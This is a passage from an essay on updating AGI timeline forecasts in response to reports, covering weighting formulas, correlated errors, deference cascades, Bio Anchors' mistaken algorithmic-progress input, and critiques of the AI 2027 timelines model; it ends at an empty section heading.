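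This difficulty applies to every way of responding to a report, including ignoring it. Any weight implies an error spread, which can be found by rearranging the formula: e² = s²(1 − w)/w. A forecaster with a spread of 0.9 who moves a tenth of the way towards a report is acting as if its error spread were 2.7, which would mean that a third of such reports miss by more than a factor of 15. One who moves nine tenths of the way is acting as if two thirds of such reports come within about 35% of the truth. Most people can tell whether they believe what their reaction implies, even if they couldn't have named an error spread themselves.

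The guess also doesn't need to be very good. If the forecaster can say only that the error spread is between 0.9 and 1.8, the new median is between 6.9 and 9.6 years. That range is wide, but it rules out both staying at 12 and adopting the report's 4.

### Why one report moves two people differently

When one reader moves much further than another after reading the same report, bias may be the reason, but the formula gives several other possible reasons. A reader whose median was 30 years, with a spread of 0.9, moves to 14.5 after the 4-year report. That is a much bigger jump than from 12 to 8, although the weight is 0.36 in both cases. A reader whose median was 3 years moves to 3.3, because the report gives them reason to expect AGI slightly later. So calling a report "an update towards short timelines" makes little sense without specifying whose timelines.

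Two readers who start from the same evidence can also disagree about how accurate the author is. Someone who has followed the author's earlier forecasts may have good grounds for using an error spread of 0.9 when a reader new to the author would use 1.8. A reader who reviewed the report in draft has already included its arguments in their prior, so its publication should hardly change their forecast.

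The spread of the prior matters as much as the report's error. A reader with a median of 12 years and a spread of only 0.4 gives the 4-year report a weight of 0.1 and moves their median to 10.8 years. That is the right response if they have evidence that the odds are two to one that AGI is between 8 and 18 years away. Most people don't have evidence that good, and a reader whose forecast never changes in response to a report should check whether their prior is too narrow.

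## How much of a new estimate is new

A forecaster can trust a report and still have little reason to change their forecast, because they may already have used most of what went into it. The forecaster with a median of 12 years gave the 4-year report a weight of 0.36, assuming that its errors were unrelated to their own. But AGI forecasters mostly look at the same charts and read each other's work, so when one is wrong, the others are often wrong in the same direction.

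### Same evidence or different evidence

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a simple example of the problem. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, flips it and gets heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so a forecaster who started at 1/2 for the two-headed coin should now say 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, a third person who hears their forecasts should also say 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and the third person should say 4/5.

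The third person can't tell from the two forecasts which of these happened, so they have to find out what the forecasters saw. The same goes for two AGI reports that would each double a forecaster's odds. Together they quadruple the odds if they rely on separate evidence, but only double them if they rely on the same evidence.

Sometimes even this isn't enough to settle the answer. In a variation on another of the paper's examples, one forecaster knows whether computing power will keep growing fast, and a colleague knows whether algorithms will keep improving fast. Each has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the other. Suppose AGI by some date is 80% likely if both happen and 20% likely otherwise. If both forecasters have good news, each will say 50%, but someone who knew what they both know would say 80%. Now suppose instead that AGI is 60% likely if both happen, 40% likely if only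 one does, and impossible if neither does. Two forecasters with good news will again each say 50%, but someone who knew what they both know would say 60%.

This is another reason to read a report and not just its headline. Satopää and colleagues distinguish between the best forecast that uses everything the forecasters know and the best forecast that uses only their stated probabilities. A reader who can see an author's data and reasoning is closer to knowing what the author knows.

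### Adding correlation to the weight

To allow for overlap, the forecaster needs one more number: the correlation, r, between their own error and the report's. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The forecaster's new estimate is a mixture, with a share w from the report and 1 − w from their own prior, so its error is the same mixture of the two errors. If s is the spread of the forecaster's error and e is the spread of the report's, the variance of the new estimate is

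(1 − w)²s² + w²e² + 2w(1 − w)rse

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s² − rse)/(s² + e² − 2rse)

Bates and Granger derived this formula in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, examine how it behaves when forecasts are very alike. With r at zero it is the same as the simpler formula. In the example, s is 0.9 and e is 1.2, so at a correlation of 0.5

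w = (0.81 − 0.54)/(0.81 + 1.44 − 1.08) = 0.23

The forecaster's median then moves from 12 years to 9.3, instead of 8.1. At a correlation of 0.75, the numerator is zero, so the forecaster should ignore the report and stay at 12 years.

A report can add nothing to a forecast even if its errors aren't perfectly correlated with the forecaster's. Suppose the author had the same evidence as the forecaster, made the same mistakes with it, and then added some of their own. The correlation between their errors would be s/e, which here is 0.75. The report would be the forecaster's own view plus noise, and Radchenko and colleagues point out that such a forecast should get no weight.

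Few people can guess a correlation directly. It is easier for the forecaster to list what might make their own forecast wrong, and ask how much of it would make the report wrong in the same way and by the same amount. If that share of their error variance is f, the correlation is f × s/e. For the same forecaster and the same report:

| Share of the forecaster's error variance that the report has too | Correlation | Weight on the report | New median | Chance of AGI within 4 years | Chance that AGI is over 30 years away |
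|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.36 | 8.1 years | 16% | 3% |
| One third | 0.25 | 0.32 | 8.5 years | 17% | 6% |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 0.23 | 9.3 years | 16% | 9% |
| All | 0.75 | 0 | 12 years | 11% | 15% |

The chance of AGI within four years hardly changes across the first three rows. With more overlap, the forecaster's median moves less, but their distribution also stays wider, and at four years these two effects nearly cancel. The chance that AGI is more than 30 years away almost triples over the same rows. So a forecaster who ignores overlap may get the four-year chance about right and still be far too confident that AGI will arrive within 30 years.

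At correlations above 0.75 the weight is negative. At 0.9 it is −0.53, and a 4-year report would move a 12-year forecast to more than 21 years. If both estimates usually miss in the same direction, and the report usually misses by more, then the truth is probably on the far side of the forecaster's own estimate. But the result is very sensitive to the correlation, since going from 0.75 to 0.9 moves the forecast from 12 years to more than 21. Radchenko and colleagues find that setting negative weights to zero makes combined forecasts more accurate when the weights have to be estimated from data. They do better still by tuning the cutoff, which they tried on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Forecasters can't tune a cutoff for AGI because there are no past outcomes to test it on, so zero is a sensible minimum.

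Overlap shifts weight towards whichever of the two estimates is more accurate, so it can increase a report's weight. If the report's error spread is 0.6, it is more accurate than the forecaster, and a correlation of 0.5 raises its weight from 0.69 to 0.86. At a correlation of two thirds the weight is 1, because the forecaster's estimate is then the report's estimate plus noise. Someone who has skimmed the same evidence that a careful author spent a year on may be in this position, in which case they should adopt the author's estimate.

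### What ten similar reports are worth

A forecaster who has read several bullish reports may feel that they can't all be wrong. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r, that number is

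n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent reports. Adding more reports barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. That limit is 1.67 here. Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low".

Suppose the 12-year forecaster reads ten reports, each with a median of 4 years and an error spread of 1.2, and the reports' errors are unrelated to the forecaster's own. If the reports' errors are also unrelated to each other, the forecaster should move to 4.7 years. If those errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the forecaster should move only to 7.2 years, not much further than the 8.1 years a single report would justify.

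It is hard to say whether 0.6 is about right for AGI forecasts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from other fields. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Not all of these figures can be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors. The *Time* figure is for the forecasts themselves, and good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth. Still, AGI forecasters share more than five pieces of information, and it would be surprising if their errors were close to independent.

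People can also make correlated forecasts from separate data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of cues, plus some noise. If two experts each use a different single cue and there is no noise, the correlation between their opinions equals the correlation between the cues. Broomell and Budescu find that the correlation between cues affects the correlation between experts more than anything else in the model. An analyst who extrapolates AI companies' revenue and an engineer who extrapolates benchmark scores may reach the same date without realizing that their forecasts are correlated. Revenue and scores have risen together, partly because better models sell better, and a slowdown in the growth of computing power would probably make both forecasts wrong.

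When choosing what to read next, a forecaster often gains more from a less accurate report with different evidence than from a more accurate one with similar evidence. Suppose they have read one report with an error spread of 1.2. Adding an equally accurate report whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first reduces the combined spread only to 1.14. Adding a report with a spread of 1.6 but uncorrelated errors instead reduces it to 0.96.

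### What AGI forecasts have in common

The most important shared input at the moment is probably METR's series of time horizons, the length of software task that AI systems can complete. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. The group had just moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They listed four main reasons:

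- they had switched to a new version of METR's series;
- they had added METR's results for three new models;
- they now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), where both had previously said 5.5;
- Kokotajlo had been so impressed by one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

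The first three reasons come from METR's data. A forecaster who had already moved their own dates earlier because of those data shouldn't move them again because the AI Futures Project did the same. The fourth is a judgement about a model that anyone could try. The group also mentioned the rapid growth of revenue from coding agents, which was public too. Researchers at AI companies had told the group in private that automated AI research was coming even sooner than the group expected. This was the evidence an outsider was least likely to have, but the group said it didn't put too much weight on it. So a shift of more than a year in two well-known forecasts contained very little new information for someone who followed METR closely, and much more for someone who had never heard of METR.

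Forecasters also take in each other's conclusions. Metaculus members and survey panelists can read the AI Futures Project's updates before they answer, and some probably do. The company researchers who influence the group presumably read its forecasts too. The group has good reason to listen to them, because if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some do must be evidence for it. But if those researchers became more confident partly because of the group's own reports, the group would be counting some of its own opinion as new evidence.

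It is hard to measure how much forecasters influence one another, because platforms, panels and research groups all respond to the same new models at about the same time. Their forecasts would move together even if nobody read anyone else's. Either way, several forecasts that move in the same month shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence.

### A test for novelty

Before giving a report any weight, a forecaster can ask which of four things it contains.

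**New data** are measurements the forecaster hadn't seen before, such as a test of a new model. They matter to the extent that they are surprising. If the forecaster's dates already assumed that time horizons would double every four months, a new result exactly on that trend makes the forecaster a little more confident in the trend but shouldn't move the dates much.

A report may contain new information because its author knows about unreleased models or private conversations. This can be the most valuable part of the report, because the forecaster can't get it anywhere else. It is also the hardest part to check, so its weight depends mostly on the author's honesty and judgement.

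An author can use familiar facts to make an argument that is new to the forecaster, for example that some bottleneck will start to matter once AI does most of the coding. Forecasters often haven't worked out everything that follows from the facts they know, so a good argument can change their forecasts without adding new facts.

Some new estimates rearrange known data, such as reviews of other people's forecasts and new models fitted to old trends. Reading them is a useful check on whether the forecaster interpreted the data sensibly the first time. They usually justify only a small change to the forecast, even when they are long and have a striking headline.

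Most reports mix new information with old, so it helps to estimate roughly how much is new. Before reading the report, the forecaster can write down the median they expect, given the author's leanings and recent events. A median of 4 years is hardly news if they expected 4. If they expected 8, something in the report probably surprised the author too, and the forecaster should look for it.

### Independent impressions and deference cascades

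Reading each other's forecasts can do more harm when people publish numbers that already reflect what they have read, a pattern called a deference cascade. Suppose five people estimate the probability of AGI by 2030. From the evidence alone, one would say 60% and the other four would each say 20%, for an average of 28%. The one at 60% publishes first. The others publish in turn, each moving halfway from their own view to the average of the forecasts already published. Their numbers are 40%, 35%, 32.5% and 31%, and the average of all five is about 40%. The first forecaster has had about half of the influence on that average, when a fair share would have been a fifth. A newcomer would also see four forecasts close together and might think that four people had independently arrived at about a third.

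Everyone in this example took other people's views into account, as they should when making a decision. The problem was that they published only their adjusted estimates. If they had also published what they thought before deferring to anyone, the newcomer would have seen one estimate of 60% and four of 20%, and could have asked the person at 60% what they knew.

Some forecasters therefore keep two numbers. Their independent impression is what they believe from the arguments and data alone, and their all-things-considered forecast also allows for what other people think. Before reading a new report, a forecaster would write down their independent impression, with the date and the main reasons. After reading, they would revise it only as far as the report's evidence and arguments persuaded them, perhaps from 12 years to 11. Their all-things-considered forecast might then be 9 years, because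 it also allows for things the author saw that they may have missed. They should plan around the 9. But they should give the 11 to a colleague who is collecting forecasts to average, because the colleague may also include the report author's forecast, which would then be counted twice.

One AI safety researcher described doing something like this in 2026. He gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deference, to avoid deference cascades. Deferring to other experts made his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but it also raised his probability of very short timelines, because some of those experts expect AGI even sooner than he does. Reporting only an adjusted median would have left out that increase.

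One objection is that nobody's impression is really independent. The same researcher said he found it hard to separate his own impression from deference to others, because his views came from talking to so many people. Forecasters also learn from one another what counts as a good argument, so they influence each other's reasoning as well as their estimates.

In the summer of 2020, for example, members of an online forum posted their AGI timelines in a shared thread. OpenAI had recently released GPT-3, an early large language model, and many of the forecasts started from it. Several people said their reasoning was similar to someone else's in the thread. One member gave a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI, then posted a second version after another member called this far too optimistic. Someone combined the forecasts, giving more weight to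 those with more votes, and the mixture had a median of June 2047. Weighting by votes probably made the overlap worse, since readers tend to vote for forecasts they already find plausible. The mixture had many contributors, but it was largely one community's reaction to GPT-3.

But the thread also contained a few forecasts that were clearly not copies. One member compared his distribution with the group's only after he had finished it, so the similarity between them was stronger evidence than if he had looked first. A specialist in deep learning hardware argued from heat, the size of atoms and the speed of light that ordinary computers would never reach AGI, and that the only real chance was quantum computing in the mid-2030s. Another member used the rule of thumb that something has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth College conference where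 AI research began, this gave a median of 64 more years. These may be poor forecasts, and an independent impression can be independent simply because it is eccentric. But they rested on considerations that someone impressed by GPT-3 could easily have overlooked, and that the forecasters themselves might have dropped if they had started by adjusting towards the group.

So the practice keeps forecasters from copying conclusions, but they still share evidence. If it lowered the correlation among ten forecasters from 0.8 to 0.6, their forecasts would be worth 1.6 independent ones instead of 1.2, a small gain for the group. The written record may help an individual forecaster more. Someone who noted in March that their dates depended on METR's trend can see, when reading a report in April, that they have already counted its main argument. If they relied on memory, they would probably find the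 argument convincing again.

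## What detail adds, and how models go wrong

The best-known AGI forecasts are detailed. *AI 2027* included a month-by-month story, five research appendices and the code for a simulation. Bio Anchors, the leading forecast of the early 2020s, included a model that readers could run themselves. Readers tend to trust detailed forecasts more, but whether they should depends on the kind of detail. Each event added to a story lowers the probability of the whole story, because one more thing has to happen. Adding a component to a model can make it more informative, because readers can check the component, replace it with their own estimate, and later compare it with what happened.

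### Why a fuller story seems more likely

If a scenario requires ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11% chance of coming true. Adding an eleventh event can't raise that figure, because two events are never more likely to happen together than either is alone.

People often judge a claim more probable when it has more detail, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in experiments published in 1983. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

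Professional analysts made the same mistake about the future. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participating analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. They asked the others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and the average was 0.47%. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so they rated the two events together as three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though the combination was less probable.

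Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then thought the win they had imagined was more likely. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) had students read a patient's case history and explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The students then rated that event as more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. Larry Gregory and colleagues (1982) gave some householders information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

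Someone who spends an evening reading *AI 2027* will have imagined in some detail how superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and may come away thinking this more likely even if they learned no new facts. The experiments don't show how big this effect is for AGI scenarios, but a forecaster can counteract it by spending some time on a rival story. *AI 2027* launched a contest for such stories, and titotal, the critic who helped correct the LEAP report, responded with one called "Slopworld".

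A story can still be a good reason to update, for example if it shows a plausible route to AGI by 2030 to a reader who thought there was none. Rejecting early AGI because this scenario has only an 11% chance would also be a mistake, since AGI could arrive by many other routes and the forecaster needs the total probability of all routes.

### Allowing for a model being wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for model error, which a report's own error bars leave out. One of their examples was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. When a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is usually far higher, and it can dominate the real risk. Their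 correction is:

P = P(model sound) × the model's answer + P(model unsound) × the answer otherwise

Take the forecaster at 15% and the report at 60% again. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the report's model is sound, and would otherwise stay at 15%, the result is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.285

or 28.5%. Most of the weight is on the fallback, the 15% that they would believe if the model were unsound. Raising the fallback by 10 points raises the result by 7 points, while raising the report's answer by 10 points raises it by only 3. A forecaster who trusts a model this little should therefore spend more time on the fallback than on the model's second decimal place.

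The forecaster's natural fallback is their old forecast, but sometimes a lower or higher number is better. If they reached 15% by extrapolating the same trend as the report, a flaw in that trend would undermine both numbers. Lowering the fallback to 8% gives a result of 23.6%. A model can also be wrong because it omits something that would make AGI arrive sooner. If the forecaster thinks this kind of mistake is more likely and raises the fallback to 25%, the result is 35.5%. Discovering that a bullish model is unsound removes one reason to expect AGI soon, but doesn't by itself show that AGI will arrive late.

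The forecaster should judge the model's soundness after seeing its answer, because an absurd answer is evidence of a mistake. The error spread of 1.2 in the earlier weight formula already allows for model error, so a forecaster who uses it should not also multiply by 0.3, which would discount the report twice.

Model builders make similar corrections to their own results. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project lowered his model's probabilities for an automated coder because he thought them too confident. He changed the probability of one by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The formula also gives 60% and 80% for someone who puts 80% on the model being sound and has fallbacks of 20% and 40%.

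### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became known as Bio Anchors. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody will be able to afford that much.

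The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 of them. No one knew how many transformative AI would need, so Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors. For each one she estimated the requirement with the methods of 2020, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce it:

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Median requirement in 2020 | Time for the requirement to halve |
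|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2 years |
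| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very long tasks | 10^38 FLOP | 2 years |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 2 years |

Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and compared it with a projection of how much computation developers could buy each year. The median was about 2050. When she posted the draft, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and might contain errors. She also asked people not to share the key graphs on social media.

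Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought the method was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if the existing approach would pay off only in the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first, so AGI should arrive earlier than Cotra's median. He also worried that readers would give the estimate more authority because the report was huge, careful and full of alternative calculations, despite its stated uncertainty.

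Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete. In his view, someone who expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology didn't need to change their mind because of it. He said the report had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some biological arguments for early AGI were weaker than he had thought, but that it might have shortened other people's.

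The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. He mentioned almost in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input.

### Where the error was

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the model's inputs with real data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The most useful figure is the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, it grew 10.7-fold a year.

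A rough version of the model shows how much the growth rate matters. The gap between GPT-3 and AGI was about twelve powers of ten. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving a date of 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, giving 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because growth in her model slows as spending approaches what the economy can support. Making the requirement ten times smaller moves the 2042 date less than two years earlier. People argued a lot about the anchors because they were strange, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's estimates hardly change if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

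Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in growth, measured on a log scale. Cotra had assumed improvements of about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Over seven years the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for something that doesn't exist yet, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then matching AlexNet was easy.

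In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. It moved the median from 2053 to 2043 but kept similar assumptions about growth. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch's numbers, the median fell to 2030.

The data have shown that Cotra's inputs were wrong, but we don't yet know that 2030 is right. Alexander judges her date by its distance from today's forecasts, and if AGI arrives in 2050, Bio Anchors will have given the right date despite its wrong inputs. The rerun's agreement with today's forecasters is unsurprising, because many of them are extrapolating the same growth.

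### What a reader in 2020 should have done

A reader in 2020 couldn't have known that algorithms would improve threefold a year. But Cotra had told them which input she had researched least, and she expected many readers to change it. Putting other values into the rough version of the model, with everything else left alone, would have given:

- 2043, if algorithms improved by 20% a year;
- 2038, if the requirement halved every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown had found for AlexNet;
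- 2033, if algorithms improved threefold a year.

None of these required a new theory of AI. A reader who took the whole range seriously would have kept a substantial probability on the early 2030s, but the published model gave less than 10% to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that the model was overconfident partly because it used single numbers instead of distributions for core inputs such as algorithmic progress.

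Daniel Kokotajlo recommended roughly this approach at the time. In a comment on the *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared its model to the ones climate scientists use and said it was a mistake to treat it as just another forecast to average in. He thought everyone should start from Cotra's framework, change the inputs they disagreed with, and then adjust for whatever the model left out. He has since recalled that he changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and got a median of about 2030.

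Someone objected to Kokotajlo that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo said he remembered the model changing his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe. The objection is a good reason not to treat his 2030 estimate as a result of the model alone. But a forecaster who writes down an assumed growth rate can find out within a few years whether it was too low, while someone with only an intuition about 2050 may have to wait until then to check it.

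Rejecting the report outright would have been a poor response too. Many of its critics reasoned that since the model could be wrong, there was nothing to worry about. Alexander calls this reasoning the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. The model was wrong about growth, and correcting that mistake moves its forecast for AGI earlier.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind the date in *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. A company with this system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

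They estimated the date in two ways. The simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 15 minutes when they wrote, and they assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Each gave a 40% to 45% chance that the growth was "superexponential", with every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

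That 10% has a large effect. If T is the length of the first doubling and a is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n)/a

As n grows, this approaches T/a. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's is about 16.3. Leaving out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research, the waiting times are:

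| Reduction at each doubling | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Getting from one to the other takes more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months at the model's value of 10%. So a reader deciding how far to trust this model should first ask whether that value is believable.

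The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between doing well on the benchmark and doing the real job. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for the same model. The medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024, were:

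| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
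| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model's median date was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The sums are only a rough guide, because medians don't add up exactly. FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks soonest, and their later date comes mostly from large codebases, work without feedback, cost and speed, and the allowance for anything else. The three dates alone don't show this. The detail helps readers because someone who has watched coding agents fail when nobody gives them tests to pass has evidence about one row of the table and can change that row. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said they liked the method partly because it splits the question into parts that people can forecast separately.

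Splitting a task into parts has its own bias, though, because any gap that the forecasters forget makes the date too early. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such forecasts have a poor record because people discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about. The catch-all row is supposed to allow for forgotten gaps, and estimates for it range from 3 months to nearly 15.

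### What titotal found

titotal, a physicist who read the model's code, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at the same moment whatever the starting horizon is. When a Reddit user started the model from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also found that the original model attached no uncertainty to the 10% reduction, one of the inputs that mattered most.

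The data also didn't determine how fast the growth was accelerating. titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six more curves, each with a different story about AI progress. All six arguably fitted the data, but their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

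Running the model backwards exposed a bug. The model implied that AI tools had made AI progress about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of their effect on algorithmic progress was only 3% to 30%. The code was meant to raise the speedup gradually from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, but it used the wrong formula, which gave 3.06 instead of 1.87 at the halfway point.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) accepted the bug, which had made the median nine months too early. It also corrected other problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and added a few small fixes. Together, these changes moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

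They kept the superexponential curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend eventually, but it is little help in judging whether it will bend in the next few years. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, and he agreed that the formula was probably too aggressive for shorter tasks.

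Their answer to the nanosecond test was better. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time, but the Reddit user changed only the horizon. The same problem can arise when anyone reruns a model with their own numbers, because some inputs belong together and changing only one can produce a combination that nobody believes.

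titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models this poor, and the authors replied that the alternative was relying on intuition alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data. A forecaster can accept most of what both sides said by giving the model a modest weight. Suppose that in April 2025 they had put 30% on the model being sound, with a fallback of 10% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The original 55% would have taken them to 23.5%, and the corrected 30% would have taken them back to 16%. Someone who had adopted the headline would have had to come down by 25 points.

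### How the scenario has fared

Unlike most stories, *AI 2027* contains enough dated claims that people can score it against what has happened. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

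The authors thought their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been accurate. Their predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but this had not visibly happened, and the authors doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as predicted. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research at the start of the scenario, and their largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI.

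The authors assigned these grades themselves, and so far the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Most forecasters of the time would have predicted steady growth in AI abilities, though at different speeds. No one can yet grade the more disputed claim that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year. Still, a pace of 75% is hard to reconcile with the view that fixing the model's mistakes had ruled out early dates. The corrected median for a superhuman coder was November 2029, while the scenario's pace since then points to 2027 for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone. It is too early to say which will be closer.

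### Rerunning a model

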